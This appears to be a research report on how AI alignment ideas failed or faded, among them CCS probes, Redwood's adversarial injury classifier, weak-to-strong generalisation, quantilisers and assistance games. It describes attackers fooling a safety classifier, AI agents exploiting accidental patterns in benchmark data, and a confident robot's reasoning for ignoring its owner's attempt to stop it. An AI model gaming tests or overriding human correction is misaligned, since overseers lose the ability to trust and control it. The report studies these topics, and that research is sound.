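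Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is limited because a linear probe may be unable to represent a given feature, and training may not find it, so they tested what CCS learns in practice. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many identified the added word perfectly instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In a model with extra training in following instructions, the result was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

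Some of this paper's groundwork appeared in forum posts earlier in 2023. Scott Emmons had pointed out that principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main direction of variation in data, did about 97 to 98% as well as CCS on the same pairs, which suggested that CCS's special loss contributed little. Fabien Roger had compared CCS with probes with random weights, and Farquhar and colleagues adopted that baseline.

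Other researchers then tried to repair the method. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito and colleagues first sorted the pairs into clusters and subtracted a separate average from each, to remove distractions such as "Banana". *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a different method that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. The paper also includes a task on which this method was bound to fail. The researchers chose to prefer poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than random guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem didn't include mentioning the sun.

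Farquhar and colleagues had predicted that later unsupervised methods would have the same trouble singling out knowledge. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduced harder tests of this problem. In one, the methods had to judge whether politicians' statements were true, and most picked up political leaning instead. Others used training data with almost no malicious examples, or mixed maths problems with political claims that have no correct answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, not even those that also learned from easy labelled examples. The prediction has held up so far, and the data is public, so anyone can test a new method on it.

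### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, a non-profit safety organisation, had the more practical aim of building a system so reliable that nobody could find it making a particular mistake. They chose physical injuries in stories as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth, and a classifier had to reject any continuation that injured a character.

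The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 examples that contractors had labelled. They then used adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that fool a system and developers retrain it on what they find. Contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier scored as less than 5% likely to do so. GPT-3 paraphrased these passages to produce more. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

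Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors needed to fool the classifier once:

| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed to fool the classifier, but an attacker with the tool still needed less than half an hour. On ordinary story text, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. With so few misses to begin with, the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

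Redwood Research presented the results in an upbeat forum post in May 2022 and later added a note at the top calling the tone overly positive. The note links to *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, where Redwood admits that the result fell well short of the original aim. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and found a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. The example is a useful correction to the conference paper, which had reported that failures became less egregious with adversarial training.

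Redwood Research did not consider this a proper negative result about adversarial training, because its own choices could explain the failure. It had asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline injuries, which did not prepare the classifier well for obvious ones. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool, so contractors could keep using the same tricks. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of the injuries. In addition, a small model can miss an injury because it misunderstands the sentence, whereas the team was worried about a capable system that causes harm on purpose.

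These explanations are more useful to later researchers than the result alone, since each suggests a change to the experiment. The team planned to switch to simple tasks that a computer could grade. By late 2023 Gavin was calling Redwood's "harmlessness finetunes" defunct, apparently in reference to this work. The survey instead listed Redwood under control evaluations, which test a plan for using an AI by secretly substituting a deliberately misaligned one. Canavan and colleagues still cite the paper in 2026 for the idea of generating adversarial examples when training data is unbalanced, which doesn't depend on whether the classifier was safe.

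### EleutherAI's blog notes

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has used short posts to report results that might have been hard to sell as papers. One concerns weak-to-strong generalisation, an idea from OpenAI's Superalignment team. Future humans may have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. As a present-day analogy, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports what happened when researchers trained a strong model on the imperfect labels of a weak one. The strong model consistently outperformed its teacher. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

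PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 0.70, the student 0.80 and the ceiling 0.90, the PGR is 0.5.

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with two small open models and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. It then tried to increase the gain and mostly failed. Training a fresh student on the first student's labels did not consistently help, and neither did filtering out suspicious labels. Adding a loss term that rewards confidence beat the standard loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training might already draw out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge about these tasks. It also warned that the negative results might not hold for larger models, and published its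 code.

Two years later, AI agents greatly improved results on a similar problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 post on an Anthropic blog, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that they spent seven days tuning earlier methods to judge which of two chat replies people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.75, resembles a failed EleutherAI experiment. Both use simple probes on the strong model's activity to find weak labels that look wrong. EleutherAI discarded the worst 10% of examples, while the agents added two more criteria and discarded half. The models and datasets also differed, so EleutherAI's result still holds for the version it tested, but it would have been a poor reason to give up on filtering.

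The agents also reused CCS. They trained a CCS probe and gave more weight to examples on which its answers agreed with the weak labels. This combination reached a PGR of 0.93. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS lacks an outside hint about which feature to look for, and the weak labels partly provide one.

Wen and colleagues report a failure of their own. They tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected they had not drawn out the model's preferences well enough. The agents had also exploited accidental patterns in the maths and coding data, so some of their gains may depend on the tests they were optimising for, although their best method did transfer to both subjects.

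EleutherAI's other notes are about mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the hope behind this method with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI predicts that the cameras will keep showing the diamond, and the diamond's owner wants to know whether it will really be there or whether someone will have tampered with the cameras. The AI's prediction looks the same in both cases, but the AI might reach it through different internal processes. A detector could then flag the unusual process.

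EleutherAI tested detectors on "quirky" models, which researchers train to answer normally when a prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. Its first note reported that new methods based on how a model computes its answer did not consistently beat baselines that use only the model's activity. For the second note, EleutherAI switched from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, and detection became much worse on tasks other than arithmetic, though Llama still showed the quirky behaviour.

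The second note's explanation is that detection worked well when the model's activity for Alice and for Bob was already far apart, and in Llama the two were closer together. Much of the success in the earlier tests may therefore have come from the choice of model. The notes made the negative results public before researchers at EleutherAI turned the work into a paper, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), which reports excellent detection on some tasks but no detector that works across all models and tasks.

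### A post-mortem on the "sharp left turn"

MIRI kept the research behind its abandoned 2017 programme private, but a smaller project there ended much more openly. From September 2022, a small team, mentored part-time by Nate Soares, tried to characterise the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. The project drifted towards a general theory of how idealised agents pursue goals.

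*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) contains team member Thomas Kwa's answers to questions about what went wrong. The team would take up a problem, decide after a few days or months that it was intractable or irrelevant, and drop it. Kwa thought they learned very little from each attempt. Nobody had much research experience. Feedback was slow because they met Soares only one week in every six, for about four hours a day. Kwa also found Soares hard to communicate with. Soares gives his own view further down the page.

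Secrecy made matters worse. Soares feared that some of his ideas could help companies build more powerful AI, so the team needed his approval to share them. The researchers found it hard to separate his ideas from their own, so they were reluctant to share anything. When they eventually spoke to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier.

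This advice is valuable for anyone setting up a research team, but a theorist could check little of it. Kwa believes two difficulties "killed a bunch of proposals": AI systems that reason about themselves, and concepts whose meaning shifts as a system learns. The dialogue does not describe the proposals or show how they failed. Gavin listed the post-mortem as the project's only output for 2023 and estimated that perhaps two people were still working on the agenda.

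### Informal notes from laboratories

Company research teams have their own outlets for work that isn't ready for a paper. Anthropic has published its *Circuits Updates* since at least May 2023, and some now mainly link to work published elsewhere. In one, Ayonrinde and Lindsey summarise their improved lens in two paragraphs and link to a longer LessWrong post, the code and a demonstration.

DeepMind's interpretability team copied the format in 2024, when it was still trying to scale up SAEs. The team described its first update as a collection of early steps, replications and negative results that did not meet its bar for a paper. It asked readers to treat them like ideas a colleague might share at a lab meeting, and said it expected to be wrong about some of them. It also tried to state how confident it was in each result and why.

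SAEs often contain dead features, which never activate. In January, Anthropic suggested "ghost grads", an extra term in the loss that gives these features a training signal. DeepMind tried it and reported in one snippet that it worked less well than resampling, which resets dead features and lets them start again. Scaling the new term by the share of features that were dead made it competitive, but DeepMind saw no compelling reason to switch. The snippet format suits results like this, which few journals would want but which could save another team a week of work. The update also reports that DeepMind tried to train SAEs on small artificial models whose workings it knew in advance, and ran into so many difficulties that it came to doubt the approach.

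### Papers, forum posts and blogs

The papers in these cases made the most exact claims, which helped others find their mistakes. Chen, Li and Xun could repair the debate theorem because every assumption behind it had been written down. Farquhar and colleagues could refute the argument for CCS because Burns and colleagues had stated it as a formula. But a paper needs a definite claim, and Redwood did not have one. Its conference paper reports what adversarial training achieved, while the forum post describes how far the project fell short, lists the team's own errors, and covers the exploding eyes, which the paper leaves out.

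Forum posts suit failures whose cause is uncertain, and they are easy to correct. Redwood, for example, put its warning at the top of the post that had presented the results, where new readers will see it. Blog notes are better for detailed measurements, but these come from few models and datasets. In EleutherAI's second note on anomaly detection, changing one model overturned many of the first note's encouraging results.

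How precisely authors described a failure seems to have mattered more for later use than where they published it. Barnes and Christiano published on a forum, but they explained the hidden flaw clearly enough for theorists to design a protocol against it. Kwa's dialogue, published in a similar place, gives later researchers no comparable technical problem to solve.

| Case | Place of publication | Kind of evidence | Later use |
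|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Forum post | Debates between people, worked examples | New protocol with proofs |
| Contrast-consistent search | Research paper | Proofs and experiments | Attempted repair, harder tests, reuse by AI agents |
| Injury classifier | Conference paper, then a more critical forum post | Timed attacks, test errors, one glaring failure | Plan for simpler tasks; later citation for its training method |
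| Weak-to-strong add-ons | Blog | 21 datasets, one pair of models, public code | No known direct use; a similar method worked in 2026 |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Forum and blog notes | Comparisons on "quirky" models | Paper from the same group |
| "Sharp left turn" project | Forum dialogue | A participant's recollections | Entry in the 2023 survey |

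## Which ideas faded without published evidence?

Redwood Research, EleutherAI and Thomas Kwa all wrote down what went wrong with their projects. Other alignment ideas seem to have dropped out of use without any such account. On LessWrong, someone asked which ideas the field had approximately abandoned and suggested six:

| Idea | Plan | What people replied |
|---|---|---|
| Impact measures | Penalise an AI for changing its surroundings more than its task requires | No reply defended them |
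| Quantilisers | Choose at random among the better options in a trusted range, instead of taking the single best | Developers now do much the same thing by accident |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Have an AI work towards a goal that only the human knows | Largely abandoned, but basically the right idea |
| Market making | Train an AI to predict what a person will believe after hearing the best arguments | No more abandoned than debate |
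| Microscope AI | Read knowledge out of a model's internals, without letting the model act | Not abandoned, and still promising |
| STEM AI | Train an AI only on science and technology, so that it knows little about people | Developers may yet turn to it |

The questioner asked what researchers had stopped working on, whether or not they were right to stop. Someone replied that the field had not really given up three of the six ideas, namely quantilisers, market making and microscope AI. The replies contain plenty of opinion but hardly any evidence that an idea failed.

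### Ideas that never had a wave

Evan Hubinger proposed market making in 2020. One model, the market, estimates how likely a person is to end up accepting an answer. A second model shows the person arguments and is rewarded for each argument that moves the market's estimate. Suppose the market starts at 30%, and a good argument would bring the person to 80%. The market learns to predict that argument and start at 80%, unless it also predicts a rebuttal. Training should settle on an estimate that no further argument changes.

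The questioner conceded that this was "only one post", and the Alignment Forum's *Market making (AI safety technique)* is a stub that lists three posts. Five years after the proposal, *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a market-making framework for groups of interacting language models, as an alternative to central oversight or having an adversary contest each answer. The similar name doesn't prove that this framework grew out of the earlier proposal. An idea with so few papers never had many researchers who could leave, so a gap of several years is weak evidence about whether it works.

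The case that microscope AI has lost ground is stronger. Chris Olah of Anthropic came up with the plan, which was to learn from a model by reading the knowledge in its internals, without relying on its outputs. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain networks completely, so fewer people are building the tools the plan would need. One defender expects developers to return to it once they face a training run that looks dangerous and do not know how to control the result. Another counts language models that write code and formal proofs as progress towards microscope AI, because people can read what the models produce. That stretches the term, since code and proofs are themselves outputs.

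One reply added a scheme for answering hard questions by letting a person consult copies of themselves, who consult further copies. The scheme is based on factored cognition, the hope that people can divide hard thinking into small, checkable pieces. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) instead raised the possibility of a "revenge of factored cognition", prompted by OpenAI's o1, a model that works through problems in many written steps. But OpenAI didn't design o1 to test the older scheme, so its success doesn't settle whether the scheme would have been safe.

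### Impact measures

A robot sent to fetch something from across a room has no reason to walk around a vase unless its reward accounts for vases, and nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. Researchers hoped to do without such a list by penalising large effects in general, but they then had to define "large".

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed measuring how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They called the method attainable utility preservation and set it out in *Conservative Agency* (2020). In simplified form, the agent receives

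R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. The designers choose n auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect if it took the action and then pursued the i-th goal as well as it could. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and doing nothing leaves the robot able to earn 8 points on the first and 5 on the second. A shortcut that smashes the vase earns a task reward of 1 but lowers the 8 to 6. The average change across the two goals is 1, so with a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 the robot receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Avoiding the vase earns a task reward of 0.8 and lowers the 8 by 0.1, so the robot receives 0.8 − 0.025 = 0.775 and goes around the vase.

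The formula uses an absolute value, so gains count as well as losses. An AI that seized a data centre would become better at pursuing almost any goal, so its penalty would be large even if it broke nothing.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms in which an agent moves one square at a time. In one of them, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate irretrievably into a corner. The penalised agent took a longer route that left the crate movable. The researchers were surprised that randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent cautious, which meant designers might not need to know in advance what people care about. Later in 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in SafeLife, much larger simulated worlds in which patterns grow and die. With a single random auxiliary goal, their agent completed its task and avoided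 many side effects, though it performed modestly worse.

The known objections are mostly about more capable agents. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the penalty covers only what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent could build a helper that pursues the task without any penalty. The helper could also hold the agent back whenever the agent's own prospects would otherwise improve, so that the formula registers almost no change. The method also requires a harmless way to do nothing, and a system that is already driving a car can't safely stop steering. Finally, someone has to choose λ. If it is too high, the agent never acts, and if it is too low, the agent ignores the penalty.

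Some people in the field had lost confidence in impact measures before the SafeLife experiments. In 2019 a grant-maker who recommended funding Turner's research wrote that impact measures were very unlikely to lead to much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. Other researchers had told the grant-maker the same, though some trusted colleagues were excited about the work. Turner then asked on LessWrong for the best reasons to be pessimistic about impact measures.

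The researchers issued no joint verdict afterwards. Turner ended a long series of posts on impact in 2020 with a conclusion that summarised the series' arguments but did not explain why work on the topic would stop. Arb Research now lists Turner among the people working on a quite different method, which prompts a model to misbehave mildly during training so that mild misbehaviour is less likely to lead to worse.

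Work on the penalty seems to have faded because researchers lost interest. The experiments went fairly well, and Armstrong's objection is a reason to doubt that the penalty would restrain a very capable agent, but it doesn't show that the penalty is useless for a weaker one. A newcomer can learn this from the published papers, but would find it harder to learn whether anyone tried to adapt the method to language models and gave up, because the papers wouldn't mention a failed attempt of that kind.

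### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, developed quantilisers to get useful work from an AI whose goal is slightly wrong. An AI that searches for the highest-scoring action may find one that scores well only because the score is mistaken. According to LessWrong's *Quantilization*, quantilisers are more a tool for thinking about this problem than a design developers could build.

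A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution γ, such as the range of things a sensible person might do. It ranks the actions by an estimated score U and keeps the best fraction q, measured by probability under γ. It then picks from that fraction at random. The actions it keeps become 1/q times as likely as before, and it never takes the others. For every action a, the new probability Q(a) therefore satisfies

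Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative. The designers need not know what it is. The expected harm from the quantiliser is

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a) = (1/q) · E_γ[c]

With q = 0.01, expected harm can rise at most a hundredfold. If a person acting normally would cause a disaster once in a million times, the quantiliser would do so at most once in 10,000 times. This holds for any score, even one that ranks every disastrous action at the top.

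Taylor also showed that no other rule earns a higher expected score with the same protection. The harm might come from one action alone, so a rule that protects against every possible kind of harm must keep each action's probability at or below γ(a)/q. A quantiliser earns the highest expected score within those limits because it gives the best action as much probability as its limit allows, then continues down the ranking until no probability is left.

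The protection weakens as the designer seeks better plans. To favour plans so good that people would think of them only once in a billion tries, the designer would need a q of about one in a billion, and the bound would then allow a billionfold increase in harm. Long tasks also weaken the protection. If an AI with q = 0.01 makes three separate choices, and only one combination is disastrous, that combination can become a million (100 × 100 × 100) times as likely.

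### Is the KL penalty a quantiliser?

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. They look for a new model π that maximises

E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the new model's outputs x. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and β sets the weight of this penalty. One reply in the LessWrong thread describes the penalty as a more elegant form of quantilisation that the field adopted by accident, because models otherwise produced mush. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give a different account in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, writing that developers mainly use it to limit the damage from errors in the reward. In neither account did developers borrow the idea from Taylor, so if the two methods are the same, people probably developed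 them independently.

To find the best model under the penalty, differentiate the objective with respect to each probability π(x), using a multiplier μ to keep the total at 1:

U(x) − β · [log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + 1] − μ = 0

Rearranging gives

π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(U(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Like a quantiliser, this rule starts from a trusted distribution and shifts probability towards high scores. A quantiliser multiplies every probability in the top fraction by the same number, whereas here the multiplier keeps growing with the score.

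If U always lies between 0 and some maximum M, then Z is at least 1 and no output can become more than exp(M/β) times as likely. The penalised model then has the same guarantee as a quantiliser with q = exp(−M/β). The limit is about 100 when M is 4.6 times β, but about 485 million when M is 20 times β, which gives very little protection.

Without a maximum score, the guarantee disappears. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln(100), about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), from its trusted distribution. Other models at the same divergence can be far more dangerous, because KL is an average and allows a very large increase in the probability of one rare output:

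| Chance of disaster under the original model | Highest chance with a quantiliser, q = 0.01 | Highest chance at the same KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | about 75% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | about 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | about 25% |

The last column is a worst case. Training would push a model towards it only if the reward favoured the disastrous output strongly enough.

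Kwa and colleagues found that whether that could happen depends on whether errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than exp(−kt) for every positive k. They proved that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some model earns an arbitrarily high expected reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

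The proof contains a recipe. Take the outputs whose reward exceeds some large t, and raise their total probability to c/t. The expected reward goes up by at least about c, while the KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1/P(U > t))

If P(U > t) = 1/t³, with t = 1 million and c = 10, the recipe raises the probability of a reward above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. Rewards above a million average 1.5 million, so the expected reward rises by about 15. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats, and it shrinks further as t grows. With an exponential tail, P(U > t) = exp(−t), the same recipe has a KL divergence close to c nats however large t is, so the penalty works as intended.

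A model this close to the original is barely more useful, provided that usefulness is not itself heavy-tailed. The reward can therefore grow without limit while usefulness barely increases. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Kwa and colleagues also studied an AI that picks at random among outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold. This is a quantiliser, with q equal to the share of the original model's outputs above the threshold. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of usefulness, the AI's average usefulness falls back to that of the original model as the threshold rises. A quantiliser is therefore still vulnerable to a bad reward, but for any fixed q it limits the harm, which a KL penalty does not always do.

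To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers examined two open ones. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens with each, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. If a model used the best one they found 1% of the time, it would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in expected reward, so the kind of attack in their proof would work poorly against these reward models. But they could not search every possible input, and later reward models may differ.

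Light-tailed errors are not sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty makes usefulness grow without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, but in practice errors and usefulness are probably related. In their counterexample, the reward is accurate for very good and very bad outputs but overrates middling ones enough to fill the top of the ranking with them. Leo Gao and colleagues had already found that optimising a small reward model too hard reduces true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of relationship between errors and usefulness explains that result, and conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself account for the success of current training.

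The penalty can also weaken over time, as the LessWrong reply noted. If developers train in several stages and measure the KL divergence from the previous stage, each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(U/β) again. With the same reward, ten stages have the same effect as a single stage with a tenth of the penalty. Some developers have dropped the penalty altogether. DAPO, a 2025 method for training reasoning models, omits it because such models move far from their starting point anyway.

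So the idea was only partly absorbed. Developers adopted the general strategy of staying near a trusted model, usually without Taylor's guarantee, and they can abandon that strategy without anyone announcing that quantilisers have failed. What became of the idea is also easy to miss, since the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists *Catastrophic Goodhart* under a broad heading for adjusting models by optimising their output.

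A few people still work on closely related ideas. LessWrong's page on the topic links to a series by Jobst Heitzig on agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum. Arb Research's 2025 survey also has an entry for satisficing, which means settling for a good enough outcome.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, an AI watches a person and infers what reward the person is pursuing. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan turned this into a two-player game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to ask and watch.

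This uncertainty can also make a robot willing to let people stop it. If the robot believes a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10, going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. Deferring to an owner who is always right is worth more, 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average, because the owner would stop the plan if it were bad.

Real owners make mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than the 2 from going ahead as long as e is below 40%. But if the robot learns more and becomes 99% sure the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10e, so the robot will ignore an owner who errs more than 1% of the time.

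A robot could safely stop listening to people if its confidence were justified, but if its designers have given it a model of people that leaves out the truth, it can become very sure of something false. Ryan Carey worked through failures of this kind in 2017. The LessWrong reply that agreed the approach had been largely abandoned gave much the same reason, that it is hard to make robust when the model is wrong. Some defenders answer that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was meant to state the problem precisely, not to be a finished solution.

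Researchers still work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, though they now usually call the problems "assistance games". In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, described what they called the first scalable way to solve them. Their assistant helps a person build a structure in Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the person has in mind. It uses a neural network to predict the person's next actions and the likely rewards, then searches ahead as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or standard reinforcement learning. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed.

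Arb Research also lists assistance among the field's active agendas in 2025. Its entry describes work on how assistants learn what people prefer when they are uncertain and see only part of the situation.

AssistanceZero removes one practical reason for neglecting assistance games, since researchers had previously solved only very simple ones. It does less to answer Carey's objection, because a Minecraft builder has a specific structure in mind and the designers can write down a space of goals that contains it. Nobody knows how to do that for everything a person might want from a general assistant.

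### MIRI's private research

Nate Soares announced in 2020 that MIRI's 2017 programme had largely failed, but he gave no technical results. MIRI had decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default, so outsiders had no earlier papers they could use to work out what went wrong.

MIRI's leaders openly said the approach had failed, so it did not fade silently. It is reasonable to consider the approach less promising on their word, since they knew the work and had little to gain from admitting failure. But a researcher with a new idea for building AI without gradient descent has no way to tell whether MIRI already tried it.

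MIRI then moved away from technical research, and the 2024 *Shallow review* described it as "a policy org now". The change made a fuller account less likely, because fewer people there would need the old results for their own work.

### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human expert, then use many copies of it to do the rest. To trust such a system, the team wanted training methods for tasks that people cannot judge and automated searches for bad behaviour. It also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to check that its tests would catch them.

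Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". These complaints were about resources and priorities. OpenAI published no assessment of whether the team's plan was working.

The team's best-known experiment, on weak-to-strong generalisation, had encouraging but incomplete results. The simplest version of the method did poorly at learning which chat replies people prefer, the task closest to how developers train assistants. That problem remained open, but the results gave no particular reason to stop the research.

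OpenAI still has several safety teams, including one called Alignment, according to Arb Research. But Arb's 2025 survey records "No named successor to Superalignment" and no public alignment agenda, only the personal views of one researcher, Boaz Barak. No team had publicly taken over Superalignment's four-year plan, so nobody was obliged to report on it.

Leike joined Anthropic, where Wen and colleagues have continued the central idea of using AI to help with alignment research in their work with Claude agents. The agents succeeded on the weak-to-strong problem, which shows that the end of the team in 2024 was a poor guide to whether AI could help with such research. Their success doesn't show that the full plan would work, because they worked towards a score that a computer could calculate, and much alignment research has no such score.

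## How common is each kind of ending?

No published study appears to count how many waves of alignment research end in published negative results and how many end in silence. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts the field's organisations and staff, but people can switch topics without changing employer, so these figures don't show which topics they left. The best source for a count is the annual survey that Gavin began in 2023, which lists agendas by name, so readers can look for the same agenda in later editions.

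### How the surveys record endings

In 2023, Gavin complained that the field lacked common knowledge, including about why people had abandoned agendas. Gavin wrote that the field had "nearly no ratchet", the device that stops a wheel from slipping back. The first edition of the post mainly listed active work. It included any agenda Gavin had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on, and Gavin warned that it probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

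The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* started from the previous year's list. It moved agendas with no public output in 2024 to a separate list and put those its compilers knew to be inactive in a "Graveyard". The compilers spent about an hour on each entry.

Most entries in the 2024 Graveyard are institutions and teams. They include the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, MIRI's agent foundations team, David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, and parts of OpenAI, for which 14 people are named. Many of these people had moved and kept working. The same edition lists Krueger's laboratory as active at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and names Jacob Hilton, one of the 14 from OpenAI, among the people working on ARC's theoretical agenda. Only one entry is a specific research project, the work on how language models interact by the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS).

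Arb Research kept the same two lists in 2025, doubled the time spent on each entry to about two hours, and promised to track "things which didn't pan out". The 2025 Graveyard includes half of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab, along with its work on JEPA, a design in which a model predicts abstract summaries of its input instead of the input itself. It also includes the "science of evals", research on how to test models reliably, with a link for readers who might disagree. These entries record that work has stopped, but not what anyone learned from it.

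Some of the most useful negative findings are listed outside the survey's Graveyard, under agendas that are still active, so a count of the Graveyard alone would miss them. In 2024 Max Harms proposed "Corrigibility as Singular Target" (CAST), which would give an AI the single goal of remaining correctable by people. Harms later published *Serious Flaws in CAST*, which Arb Research lists among the year's outputs, along with a paper by Ram Potham that makes a safety case for the same approach. David Matolcsi, whom the 2024 edition named among ARC's theorists, wrote *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, which the 2025 edition lists under that agenda. The survey's compilers found technical critiques somewhat rare and thought they had probably missed many.

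### Thirteen agendas, two years later

The count below is this report's own and covers thirteen agendas. These are all the agendas whose 2023 heading identified both who was doing the work and what they were working on, except those in a section on laboratories with miscellaneous projects. "Continuing" means that the 2025 edition has an entry for much the same plan. "Renamed or merged" means that the plan survives with a different scope, different people or a new name. "Ended with reasons" means that someone who worked on the agenda publicly explained why they stopped.

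| Agenda in 2023 | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus: how structure forms during training | Own entry | Own entry with a broader heading | Continuing |
| Redwood Research: control evaluations | Own entry | Entry on control | Continuing |
| ARC: theory | Entry on heuristic arguments | Entry on heuristic explanations | Continuing |
| Google DeepMind: scalable alignment | Own entry | Entry on debate | Renamed or merged |
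| Anthropic: externalised reasoning oversight | No public output | Entry on monitoring written reasoning | Renamed or merged |
| Conjecture: cognitive emulation | Entry on "cognitive software" | No public output | Renamed or merged |
| EleutherAI: interpretability | Own entry | Work appears under other headings | Renamed or merged |
| Redwood Research: mechanistic anomaly detection | Entry naming people from other groups | Part of heuristic explanations | Renamed or merged |
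| ACS: agents made of smaller agents | Own entry | Part of broader entries | Renamed or merged |
| OpenAI: Superalignment | Active entry; team name in Graveyard | No named successor | Ended with reasons |
| "Sharp left turn" project | No entry | No entry | Ended with reasons |
| ACS: interactions between language models | Graveyard | No entry of its own | Ended without reasons |
| Victor Levoso: interpreting a Google learning system | No entry | No entry | Ended without reasons |

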